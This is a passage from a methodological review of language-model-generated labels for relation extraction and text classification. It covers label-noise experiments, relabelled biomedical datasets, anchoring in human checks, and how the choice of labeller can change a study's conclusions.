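*Luna* (2024) used a procedure of this type to label whether a source text supported a model's answers. GPT-4 Turbo received the source and the answer split into sentences. It listed the source sentences that supported each sentence of the answer, and it also judged the answer as a whole. If it called the whole answer supported but found no support for one of the sentences, the item went back for another round. The same check is easy to apply to relations. If a model gives the label "founder" but cites no supporting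 words, a program can detect the contradiction without understanding the sentence.

Some evidence suggests that staying close to the wording of the supplied text reduces errors. *RefChecker* (2024) had people check individual claims in the answers of seven models, and found that answers were more factual when they copied more from the supplied text. This is a correlation, and it may arise because questions that a model can answer by copying are easier.

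A real quotation can still support the wrong label. In the fisheries study, the AI set-ups had to give passages as evidence, and all but one of the passages were found in the papers, but kappa was still below 0.10. The test for genuine passages was also lenient, because it accepted a passage if its word counts were similar enough to the text, which common words such as "the" and "of" make easier. A stricter program would remove punctuation and line breaks and then require an exact match. That would only confirm that the words are in the paper, so someone would still have to decide whether they express the relation, and for the right pair. Quotations speed this up because the checker reads one phrase instead of a whole paper.

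### Fixed evidence and retrieved passages

When the evidence comes from a search, two labellers may disagree because they read different pages, as may have happened in the study by Hu and colleagues. Researchers can avoid this with a frozen evidence bundle, which means running the search once, saving the passages for each item and giving every labeller the same set. Shihab and colleagues did this in an audit where models from three commercial developers judged saved textual evidence.

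A bundle of saved passages also lets the team distinguish search failures from reading failures. Suppose that 100 relations are true, the search finds a supporting passage for 80 of them, and the model recognises the relation in 90% of those passages. It will find 72 relations. The search missed 20 and the model missed eight, so a better model could recover at most eight. Without saved passages, the team would see only the 72 and might spend money on the wrong improvement. Saved passages also let the team repeat the test when a new model comes out, while a live search would return different pages by then.

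For labels taken from a dataset of sentences, the source sentence already works as a frozen bundle of one item. If the evidence is often in neighbouring sentences, the team can add them for every labeller, expert or model, and save the longer passage as the source text. The team should not attach a label to a different passage from the one the model read.

Retrieved text creates this problem. If a search adds an encyclopedia entry about Microsoft to the sentence about Building 99, the label "founder" becomes correct for the combined text but is still wrong for the sentence alone. A team filling a knowledge base could use that label and cite the entry as its source, but a team training a classifier on the sentence could not.

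## Experiments that train models on the labels

How useful labels are for training depends on the kind of errors they contain, as well as on how well they agree with experts. The simulations by Reidsma and Carletta suggested that random errors harm a classifier less than systematic ones. A classifier can average out random errors and may even become more accurate than its labeller. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives an example of systematic error, a language model that consistently misclassifies certain topics.

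The labeller from the earlier example finds 90% of the true cases of a relation and wrongly accepts 10% of the other pairs. If the relation "formed on" holds for 50 of 1,000 pairs of a company and a date, the labeller produces 45 correct positive labels and 95 wrong ones, a precision of 32%. Relations can easily be this rare in practice. *M-BRe* (2025) used language models to look for training examples in 4,401 unlabelled sentences and describes the relations in them as very sparse.

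The effect on a trained classifier depends on which sentences have the 95 wrong labels. If the errors are random, about a tenth of the sentences of each type without the relation are mislabelled, and a classifier that learns the most common label for each type will still label all of these sentences correctly. If all 95 are sentences about a stock market listing, the classifier will learn that a listing date is a founding date. The labeller's precision, recall and kappa are the same in both cases.

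Balancing the training data makes even random errors more harmful. Many teams discard pairs labeled "no relation" until both labels are equally frequent. In this example, they would keep all 140 pairs labeled positive and 140 of the 860 labeled negative. Of the remaining pairs that lack the relation, 41% would be wrongly labeled as having it, up from 10%.

### Deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can test the effect of different errors by corrupting correct labels. Ye, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025), using SemEval, a dataset of sentences labelled with nine types of relation. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1,749 sentences. They also trained it on labels from five large language models. The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples.

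| Source of training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, errors spread over all relations | 50% | 65% |
| Corrupted, errors always towards one similar relation | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48% | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 43% | 49% |

(For the language models, label accuracy comes from the test sentences.)

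The gap between the first two rows comes mostly from how often each wrong label appears. When the errors are spread over eight wrong relations, each wrong label appears on about 6% of the sentences of a given type, and the right label appears on 50%. When all the errors go to one relation, the right and wrong labels each appear on 50%, so BERT has no basis for learning one over the other.

Language models' errors had an effect between these two extremes. Across ten cases, including some where the prompt contained worked examples, BERT was more accurate than its labeller in nine, but by only 2 to 8 points, compared with 15 points for the evenly spread errors. Ye and colleagues also found that different language models confused similar relations. Their method, SiDyP, compares each label with those of similar sentences and gradually revises the doubtful ones. It raised accuracy by 8 points on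 average over plain training in the tests with GPT-4o, Mixtral and the two Llama 3.1 models.

One-directional errors do the most harm when they are nearly as common as the correct label. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025), a classifier that sorted questions by type was about 94% accurate when 20% of the labels were wrong, whether the errors were spread out or went in one direction. When 40% were wrong, accuracy was 92% with spread-out errors and 73% with one-directional errors.

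In a newer experiment, the type of labelling error mattered even when only 20% of the labels were wrong. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a classifier called Laya to answer questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a support request. The language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote all 2,818 training messages and their labels. Random errors in 20% of the labels lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 83.5%. Replacing 20% of the labels with the option that Laya most easily confused with the right one lowered accuracy to 79.4%, about the same as training on 564 messages with clean labels. Each result with errors comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri picked the confusable options by looking at the test items, which may have exaggerated the difference.

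### Relations that the labels leave out

Training labels can also omit relations that the text expresses. *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, 2024) studies this problem in data where a language model writes a text to match a given set of facts. A model asked to write that Ted lives in New York may add the city's population. The labels lack this added fact, which the researchers call a hallucination. Unlike the unsupported and out-of-list labels discussed so far, these labels are correct but incomplete.

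Rogulsky and colleagues distinguish relevant hallucinations, which express a relation on the label list, from irrelevant ones, which express something else. They trained relation extraction models on complete and incomplete versions of the data and tested all of them on the complete version.

| Change to the training data | Recall, complete labels | Recall after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with over half of the relations unlabelled | 68.8% | 29.6% |
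| Short texts with 28% of the labels deleted | 93.0% | 73.9% |
| Short texts joined to unlabelled text with relevant facts | 93.0% | 73.0% |
| Short texts with irrelevant facts added by Llama 2 | 93.0% | 91.0% |

Relevant hallucinations lowered recall by 19.1 to 39.2 percentage points, and irrelevant ones lowered it by about two. Precision changed much less, and on documents it rose from 90% to 95%. The models trained on incomplete labels were therefore usually right when they named a relation, but they had learned to leave many relations out. The result for documents is less certain than the others because it compares DocRED with its revision, Re-DocRED, and the two may differ in more than the number of labels.

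Language models that label existing sentences can cause the same problem. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 labeled most of the real relations in the CrossRE pairs "no relation", and a classifier trained on those labels would probably learn to miss such relations too.

Rogulsky and colleagues also tested a way to find texts that contain unlabelled facts. A program joins the labelled facts into one sentence, and a model trained to recognise implication predicts whether that sentence implies the text. If the text contains facts missing from the labels, the sentence does not imply it. The best model detected these texts with an F1 of 92.2. The check suits texts that a language model wrote from a list of facts, but it would be little use for ordinary news or research papers, where almost every sentence contains information that its relation labels don't cover.

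### Four relabelled biomedical training sets

A direct test of model labels keeps the training sentences the same and changes only the source of the labels. In *A Library Perspective on Supervised Text Processing in Digital Libraries*, Kroll, Sackhoff and colleagues (2024) ran this test on relations that a medical library might want to index, using the CDR, DDI and ChemProt datasets. Two training sets came from ChemProt, one for whether a chemical regulates a protein and one for the direction of regulation.

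The researchers wrote the prompts with a pharmaceutical expert in a single two-hour session. For the yes/no relations, GPT-4o answered up to three versions of the question about each sentence, and two yes answers were enough for a positive label. Relabelling all four training sets cost about $130. To produce the distant supervision labels, the researchers matched the entity pairs against medical databases. They then trained BioLinkBERT, a small model for biomedical text, on each set of labels and tested it on the original test sets.

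| F1 | Distant labels | Classifier trained on them | GPT-4o labels | Classifier trained on them | Classifier trained on expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR (chemical causes disease) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| ChemProt (chemical regulates protein) | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| DDI (drugs interact) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Classifiers trained on GPT-4o's labels outperformed those trained with distant supervision on all three yes/no relations, and by a wide margin on drug interactions. Their F1 scores were between 0.07 and 0.19 lower than those of classifiers trained on expert labels. Kroll and colleagues consider the quality sufficient for their purposes, which is fair for a library whose only alternative is distant supervision, but a library that already has expert labels would lose accuracy by replacing them.

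The classifiers also made the same kinds of errors as GPT-4o. On drug interactions, GPT-4o's labels had a recall of 89% and a precision of 55%. The classifier trained on those labels had a recall of 95% and a precision of 48%, compared with 92% and 67% after training on expert labels. On CDR, GPT-4o missed 41% of the relations, and the classifier trained on its labels missed a third.

Some of GPT-4o's apparent mistakes may come from the reference labels. The experts labelled relations in CDR and ChemProt for whole abstracts rather than single sentences, so Kroll and colleagues marked every sentence that mentioned a related pair as expressing the relation. If an abstract concludes that a drug causes a disease, a sentence that merely lists the two together gets a positive label, and GPT-4o's rejection of it counts as an error. The test sets have the same flaw, which favours the classifier trained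 on expert labels. The DDI labels apply to individual sentences, so the loss of 0.14 there is the most trustworthy of the three.

The results for the direction of regulation are hard to interpret because GPT-4o's labels had an F1 of 0.03. This is lower than random guessing would produce and suggests an error in how the study coded or scored the answers. A classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 of 0.25, compared with 0.67 for one trained on expert labels.

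### Adding relations that annotators missed

Instead of replacing human labels, a language model can fill the gaps in them. Gaps are hard to avoid in whole documents. A DocRED document has 19.5 entities on average and the dataset has 96 relation types, so an annotator would have to consider about 37,000 possible triples, counting "no relation" as a further type. Li, Jia and Zheng (2023), in *Semi-automatic Data Enhancement for Document-Level Relation Extraction with Distant Supervision*, added relations to Re-DocRED in four steps:

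1. GPT-3.5 reads a document and its list of entities, and writes at least 20 relations in its own words.
2. A second model compares each proposal with all 96 relation types in both directions. It can match "David Lean worked for London Films" to the relation "employee" from London Films to Lean.
3. A program keeps the best match if its score is above 0.6 and the entities are of the right types.
4. For the test set only, two crowd workers check each relation against the document, and a third settles disagreements.

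The workers accepted 71.3% of the proposals, which added 2,078 relations to the 17,448 already in the test set. Nobody checked the additions to the training set. If they were about as accurate as the proposals for the test set, nearly three in ten were wrong.

The next table shows how a relation extraction model built on RoBERTa-large scored on the extended test set.

| Training labels | F1 | Recall of the original relations | Recall of the added relations |
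|---|---|---|---|
| Re-DocRED | 73.2 | 71.7% | 2.2% |
| With 10,573 GPT-3.5 additions | 72.9 | 70.0% | 12.3% |
| With 17,629 GPT-3.5 additions | 73.3 | 72.4% | 21.9% |

The additions barely changed F1, and nearly all of the improvement was on the added test relations. GPT-3.5 had proposed the added relations in both the training and test sets, so the model may partly have learned which relations GPT-3.5 tends to propose. With a smaller BERT model, F1 rose by about one point.

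The GPT-3.5 additions helped somewhat more when the human labels were missing more relations. Adding them to the original DocRED labels raised the RoBERTa model's F1 from 46.5 to 49.8. They were still a poor substitute for Re-DocRED's additions, which people had revised and which raised F1 to 73.2. However, this comparison favours Re-DocRED, because it added far more relations and most of the test set follows its labelling.

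### Human and model labels for text classification

The largest comparisons of human and model labels come from text classification, where each label applies to a whole text rather than a pair of entities. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, repeated 14 labelling tasks from published social science studies. The original labels were in password-protected archives, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training. For each task, they trained BERT on different sets of labels and tested it on 1,000 texts labelled by people. These are the median scores over the 14 tasks.

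| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 250 human labels | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| BERT, 1,000 human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERT, 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 itself | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

With 1,000 labels from either source, the classifiers had similar F1 scores but made different errors. GPT-4 applied the labels too often, and so did the classifier trained on its answers. The classifier's median precision was almost the same as GPT-4's, so training seems to have passed on this tendency without making it much worse. Pangakis and Wolken nevertheless warn that training would magnify any bias in GPT-4's labels.

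The GPT-4 labels also required human work, because the researchers used 250 human-labelled texts for each task to adjust and check the prompt. The fairest comparison for a team with only 250 human labels is therefore between the first and third rows. On these tasks, using those labels to develop a prompt worked much better than training BERT on them directly.

Weak labellers can do much worse. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that training on labels from a model with 3 billion parameters reduced a classifier's accuracy on product categories from 96% to 66%. Both the labeller and the classifier did badly on rare categories, so rare relation labels may have the same problem. Accuracy also stopped improving earlier as the researchers added more model-labelled examples. The classifiers' predictions were unstable, even with a larger labeller.

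### Hate speech, active learning and 25,000 cheap labels

Stronger models have since changed the comparison. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. For each comment, six crowd workers, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5-122B answered whether it refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively. A comment counted as hostile if both answers were yes.

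The study also tested active learning, which uses the classifier's predictions to help choose which comments to label. Training began with 30 labelled comments. In each of ten rounds, the program selected 50 more, usually those with the least certain predictions, and then retrained the classifier. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over four small classifiers. For active learning, it shows the results of the best-performing selection rule.

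| Training comments | Human labels | GPT-5.2 labels | Qwen3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 chosen at random | 0.691 | 0.704 | 0.668 |
| 530 chosen by active learning | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.673 |
| 3,800 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| 24,774 | not labelled | 0.750 | 0.735 |

For the same number of labels, those from GPT-5.2 were about as useful for training as those from the crowd workers. The main advantage of GPT-5.2 was its price. The 3,800 human labels cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool for $28, plus about $6 to filter out irrelevant comments first. Training on this larger set gave better results than training on the human labels for three of the four classifiers. The fourth scored 0.740 with the human labels and 0.718 with the larger set.

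Active learning gave at most a small improvement over random selection. The filter had already removed most comments that were not about immigration, which left less for active learning to do. Active learning might help more with relation data where very few pairs are related.

These human labels are a fairly weak baseline, and expert labels might have produced better classifiers. Only one crowd worker labelled each training comment, and on comments that three workers labelled, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43. Crowd workers agreed with only 61% of GPT-5.2's hostile labels, yet classifiers trained on its labels were as good as those trained on the human labels.

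The kinds of error also depended on the labeller. Classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged about 2.1 comments for each hostile one they missed. The ratio was almost the same for classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels, but 3.2 for those trained on Qwen3.5's. Both language models, and two further versions of the prompt or settings, labelled far too many comments about border control as hostile. GPT-5.2's rate on this topic was 49 percentage points above the human rate. Because the models share this systematic error, adding labels from another of them would not correct it.

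Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors were made with over 90% confidence, compared with 11% to 30% for GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for Qwen3.5's. Part of the difference may come from the larger training sets. Whatever the cause, a team that sends only low-confidence predictions to a human reviewer would miss more errors.

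The wording of the task also affected the trained classifier. When GPT-5.2 answered one overall question instead of two, it labelled 30% of the pool hostile instead of 22%. With 3,800 labels, classifiers trained on the one-question version scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower than those trained on the two-question version. A relation prompt could also ask two questions, first whether the sentence connects the two entities and then which relation it states.

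### Adding expert labels to model labels

A small expert-labelled set can correct a classifier that has learned from model labels. *khammoon* (2026) shows this for a program that splits Thai words into their smallest meaningful parts. The project first trained the program on model labels, then continued training it on either human labels alone or an equal mix of human and model labels. The table gives F1 for finding the boundaries between these parts.

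| Model labels | No further training | Then human labels only | Then half human, half model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| After two rounds of correction | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Finishing training on human labels removed most of the errors that the program had learned from uncorrected model labels. Mixing uncorrected labels back in undid some of this improvement, but once they were corrected, the mix worked as well as human labels alone. The scores were so close to perfect that they left little room for differences, which would probably be larger on a harder task such as relation labelling.

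*Generating Diverse Training Samples for Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2025) combined human-labelled sentences with examples written by a language model. The mixture gave better results than either source alone in most settings, but the benefit shrank as the number of human-labelled sentences grew. On all four datasets, a classifier trained only on the generated examples also did better than the language model did when asked to label the relations directly.

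When human labels are noisy, adding model labels to a training set sometimes helps more than extra human labels do. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) added texts to a crowd-labelled training set, and labelling those texts with a language model worked better than using human labels in 12 of 18 comparisons. Empathy scores are subjective, so this is weak evidence about whether a model can replace a specialist who follows a detailed relation codebook.

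Expert labels remain valuable for such specialist tasks. Training on *BioTriplex*, a set of expert-labelled relations between genes and diseases, raised the F1 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.22 to 0.63 over 21 relation types. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model, reached 0.54 with five examples in its prompt. The study did not train Llama on Claude's labels, but Claude's lower score suggests that they would have been less useful for training than the experts' labels.

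The relation experiments in this section that trained on model labels used labellers from 2024 or earlier. The TikTok results suggest that newer labellers would narrow the gap with expert labels, but they do not show how much it would narrow for relations.

### Why the test set needs independent labels

Using a model's labels as the reference is especially misleading for a classifier trained on labels from the same model. In the example of 1,000 pairs, a classifier that reproduced all the model's answers would have an F1 of 1.00 on a test set labelled by that model. Its true F1 would be 0.47, because only 45 of its 140 positive answers are right. A classifier that labelled every pair correctly would also score 0.47 on the model-labelled test set.

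An incomplete test set can also make a good classifier look bad. One of the models that Rogulsky and colleagues trained on DocRED had a precision of 67.5% on the DocRED test data and 94.9% on the more complete Re-DocRED test data. Many of its apparent false positives were probably real relations that DocRED's annotators had missed.

Khan and Misri added errors only to the training labels. The training and test labels both came from Qwen3.8-27B, so the experiment measures how well Laya recovers Qwen's original answers. It cannot detect a mistake that Qwen made consistently in both sets, and Khan and Misri acknowledge that it shows nothing about human labels.

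Human test labels contain errors too. Nahum and colleagues estimate that language models may perform up to 15% better than their scores on mislabelled test data. However, labels that people made without seeing a model's answers are less likely to favour a classifier trained on that model's labels.

Having people check a model's proposed relations only partly solves the problem. The workers who reviewed GPT-3.5's additions to Re-DocRED could remove false relations, but they could not add ones that GPT-3.5 had missed. For a sound estimate of recall, experts need to label a random sample of pairs from scratch, including pairs for which the model proposed no relation.

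## How published datasets check their model-made labels

A team that publishes millions of model-made labels can have people check only a tiny share of them, so the method of checking matters a great deal. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* is the largest of the four examples here, with labels for the topic, format and quality of 23.6 billion web pages, or 24 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Zhou and Yu (2023), in *High-throughput Biomedical Relation Extraction for Semi-Structured Web Articles*, had a model label relations such as "is a treatment for" on three medical websites. Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026), in *LAMUS*, labelled sentences from US Supreme Court opinions by their role in the argument, such as fact, rule or conclusion. Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text*, labelled short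 messages for details such as when a symptom occurred and whether the person had recovered. Only Zhou and Yu's labels describe relations, but the same questions about checking apply to all four.

| | Labelling model | Items labelled | Items checked | Checkers saw the model's label first? | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* | EAI-Distill-0.5b | 23.6 billion pages | 1,150, by three people each | Not stated | Kappa 0.48 to 0.74 between people and two other models |
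| Zhou and Yu | SOLAR 70B | 490,055 candidate relations | 155, by one expert | Yes, with reasons | F1 0.88, no kappa with the expert |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-3-70B | 2.9 million sentences | 600, by two experts | Not stated | 90.5% and 87.8% with the model, kappa 0.85 between the experts |
| Van Supranes and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 1,920 messages | 150, by one author | Apparently yes | All labels accepted in 76.7% of messages |

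### People compared with a different model

A model with half a billion parameters labelled the whole *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* collection. The team trained it on a sample of the labels that Qwen2.5-32B had given to about 105 million pages. For the human check, two groups of three people each labelled 575 pages on four of the twelve questions: subject, document type, depth of reasoning and education level. The team compared the human labels with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, neither of which labelled the collection.

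Kappa averaged 0.46 between two people and 0.64 between a person and a model. Between the two models, it was 0.81. Each of the six people agreed more with either model than with anyone else in their group. The team uses this result to justify treating models as the reference in its other tests.

The three figures are consistent with the models simply making fewer errors than the people do. On a balanced yes/no task where errors are independent, kappa between two labellers is (2a − 1) × (2b − 1), where a and b are their accuracies. A kappa of 0.46 between people then implies that each is 84% accurate, and 0.81 between models implies 95%. Kappa between a person and a model should therefore be about 0.61, close to the 0.64 observed. The calculation is rough, because the real questions have more than two answers, but it gives no sign of a tendency that the models share and people lack, such as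 the one in the Brazilian legal data. It cannot rule out an error that people and models have in common, because that would raise all three figures.

The human check is also weak evidence about the small model that produced the published labels. On average, the small model's agreement with two reference models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was within 3% of its teacher's, but the gap varied widely between questions. On the question about faults in the extracted text, such as leftover menus, kappa on a random sample was 0.74 for the teacher and 0.27 for the small model, and raw agreement was 93% and 79%. Nobody in the human check labelled this question, so anyone who filters pages by it is relying on the weakest labels without knowing how well they agree with human ones.

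### Seeing the model's answer first

Zhou and Yu paired the title of each web page, usually a disease, with every medical term on the page. SOLAR, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, then answered yes or no for each pair and gave a reason. Removing duplicates left 248,659 accepted relations. To check the method, a medical expert labeled 155 pairs after reading six models' answers and reasons for each, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled. Zhou and Yu chose this procedure to make her labels more stable.

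Hiding the models' names prevented the expert from favouring GPT-4, but she could still see the models' majority answer and the arguments for it. One page says that people with antisocial personality disorder may change jobs without a plan or fail to look for work. GPT-4 and SOLAR both accepted "employment" as a manifestation of the disorder and gave fluent reasons about irresponsible behaviour. Zhou and Yu describe this as over-interpretation. A checker who reads such reasons before judging the label may find it defensible, even if she would never have chosen it herself.

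This effect, called anchoring, may explain why one labeller in the study of product types agreed with PaLM much more often after reading its explanations. Suppose an expert working alone would agree with a model on 80 of 100 yes/no items. If she sees the model's answers first, she may accept half of the other 20 because they look reasonable. Her agreement with the model then rises to 90%, although its labels have not changed. If a second expert does the same, and the two experts' objections are independent, their agreement with each other rises from 68% to 82%.

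Some of these changes may be improvements, because a model's answer can help people notice their mistakes. But the check now measures how often an expert accepts a label, which is an easier standard to meet than choosing the same label on her own.

The symptom labels had the easier kind of check. GPT-4.1 labelled each message for four attributes: the type of evidence for the symptom, its timing, recovery, and how uncertain the wording was. Van Supranes and colleagues report that one author then audited 150 messages, and that acceptance ranged from 87.3% of labels for uncertainty to 98% for recovery. The author accepted all four labels in only 115 messages (76.7%). The 38 rejected labels were spread over the other 35 messages, so nearly all of those had just one error. A dataset with several labels per item can therefore look much better when its makers count accepted labels than when they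 count items with every label accepted.

In the same study, GPT-5 also wrote variants of messages that differed in one attribute, and two researchers independently reviewed 100 texts for each attribute. Both recognised the intended attribute in 98 texts for recovery and 95 for timing, but in only 73 for type of evidence and 74 for uncertainty. In the audit, the single author had accepted 94% of the labels for type of evidence. The audit used different texts and a different standard, so the gap does not measure anchoring. Adding a second reader did show that indirect evidence is hard to judge, which was hard to see from the audit.

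Alansari and colleagues had an annotator check GPT-4o's hallucination labels. To prevent anchoring, they showed the annotator the question, the reference answer and the response being judged, but not GPT-4o's label. The annotator and GPT-4o agreed 91.1% of the time, which is better evidence than the same figure from an audit in which the annotator sees the label. Because they used only one annotator, they could not compare this figure with agreement between people.

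Experts can first label the sample without seeing the model's answers, then see those answers and revise their labels. This keeps the first labels independent of the model and helps the experts catch careless mistakes. If the team publishes the labels from before and after revision, readers can see how many the experts changed after seeing the model's answers.

### Why an F1 of 0.88 was not enough

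The expert's labels in the biomedical study could have favoured the models, but the results are still poor. Zhou and Yu report an F1 of 0.882 for SOLAR and 0.881 for GPT-4, and conclude that the two perform comparably. Their published scores allow a reconstruction of the counts:

| | SOLAR | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| True relations accepted (of 140) | 120 | 115 |
| False relations rejected (of 15) | 3 | 9 |
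| Accuracy | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Kappa with the expert | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The expert accepted 140 of the 155 candidates, so a program that always answered yes would have been 90% accurate, with an F1 of 0.95. None of the six models matched either figure. Filtering with SOLAR raised the share of true candidates only from 90.3% to 90.9%. SOLAR and GPT-4 agreed with each other far more (kappa 0.59) than either agreed with the expert.

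Part of the disagreement may come from formatting, because Zhou and Yu counted every badly formatted answer as wrong. Fifteen false relations are too few to show reliably how well a model rejects them.

The sample may not represent the full dataset either. SOLAR accepted 85% of the 155 sampled candidates but only about 66% of all 490,055. A random sample of this size should have come within about seven points of 66%. If the full set has a higher share of false relations than the sample, its accepted relations could be less accurate than the sample's.

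### When the reported kappa is between the checkers

Wang and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.85 in their abstract as confirmation of the quality of their labels. This kappa measures how well the two experts agreed with each other. If the experts worked without seeing the model's labels, replacing all of the model's labels with random ones would leave the kappa at 0.85. High agreement between experts makes their labels a better standard for judging the model's labels, but the two sets still have to be compared.

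The paper later reports each expert's agreement with the model. One expert agreed with it on 90.5% of the 600 sentences and the other on 87.8%. The sample had 100 sentences from each of the six categories, so chance agreement with either expert is one in six, and the kappas are about 0.89 and 0.85. The model therefore did well, and the headline figure is close to the right one by coincidence. The published counts also imply that both experts rejected the model's label on at least 27 sentences.

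The experts worked independently of each other, but Wang and colleagues do not state whether the experts could see the model's labels. If they could, all these figures are probably too high. The average of 89.2% is not an estimate for the whole corpus, because rules and analysis each make up 27.6% of the corpus's sentences but only a sixth of the sample. Without agreement figures for each category, readers cannot reweight the average.

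In a second check in the same project, Wang and colleagues reversed the roles and had GPT-4 review human labels on 4,042 sentences from Texas criminal cases. They gave GPT-4 the assigned label and asked whether it was correct, so this check was not blind either. GPT-4 flagged 1,058 sentences, and human reviewers confirmed that 273 of those labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate that 785 labels, or 19.4%, were wrong, and say that further manual checks found the additional errors. But 785 is also the number of flagged sentences whose labels the reviewers had judged correct. The two groups may have been mixed up, so it is unclear whether the error rate was nearer 7% or 19%.

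### What papers report about their annotators

Missing details are common in work with human annotators too. *Who Annotates in NLP?* examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and journals between 2018 and 2025. These are the shares of tasks for which the papers gave each detail:

| Detail | Reported |
|---|---|
| How the annotators were recruited | 90.4% |
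| Their expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Guidelines made available | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Papers usually report who the annotators were and how much they labelled, but much less often what rules they followed or whether they were trained to apply them. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output gave fewer details than papers that used people to build a dataset. Human checks of model-made labels are similar to evaluation, so they may well be among the most poorly reported.

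Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021. In 2022 the conferences introduced an author checklist that includes questions about data and annotation, but the survey finds no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and progress slowed afterwards. The survey covers papers found by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation". This may favour papers that take annotation seriously, so the true reporting rates could be lower.

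The survey is itself a model-labelled dataset, because Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details from the papers. The researchers checked the method against 72 tasks in 41 papers, which at least two people had labelled independently before resolving their disagreements. Labelling those 41 papers took about €6,300 of staff time, while using the model on the full collection cost €8,300. The researchers started with 61 papers but dropped 20, either because they could not agree how many annotation tasks a paper contained or because it had more than three complicated tasks. The check therefore shows how well the model handles fairly clear papers, and it may do worse on the messier ones in the full collection.

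### When the model or prompt changes a study's conclusion

Many researchers test hypotheses with model-made labels, and the choice of labeller can decide the result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science datasets, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

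For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and one on each set of model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

risk = (false positive rate + missed effect rate + reversed effect rate) / 2

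The risk was 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest, which had around a billion parameters. The baseline of drawing conclusions at random would score 62.5% by this formula. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology and framing. Even when a model's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the estimated effect size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

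Mostly accurate labels can still produce a false finding if errors are more common in one group than in another. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 sentences about US companies with 1,000 about foreign ones, and 10% of each group state when a company was formed. A model labels all of these correctly, but it also applies the label "formed on" to stock market listings, which appear in another 2% of the US sentences and 8% of the foreign ones. The model's labels are 95% correct, but they show the relation in 12% of the US sentences and 18% of the foreign ones, a highly significant difference in a standard test (p < 0.001).

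A dishonest researcher could easily exploit the choice of labeller. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a false positive. Where there was a real difference, they found a combination that hid it in 98.1% of cases and one that reversed it in 68.3%. Readers would have little chance of noticing, because each combination looks reasonable by itself.

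Careful prompting did little to prevent honest mistakes. Differences between tasks accounted for 21% of the explained variation in risk, the model's accuracy for 8%, and the prompt for less than 1%. The risk was highest for results near the significance threshold, where error rates approached 70%. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a changed conclusion. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But GPT-5.2's tendency to label comments about border control as hostile is a dangerous error, because it would distort any comparison between groups when some discuss border control more than others.

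Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk of drawing wrong conclusions from a model's labels, so an expert kappa of 0.85 is little evidence that such conclusions will hold. Human labels alone gave the best protection against false positives. With only 100 of them, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when Baumann and colleagues combined human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections brought the rate down to the intended level but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

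Few guides to model labelling address these problems. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested language models as annotators in social science or gave advice on using them. Of the 85 that recommended using the models, 48 did not discuss validating the labels.

### What a dataset paper should report

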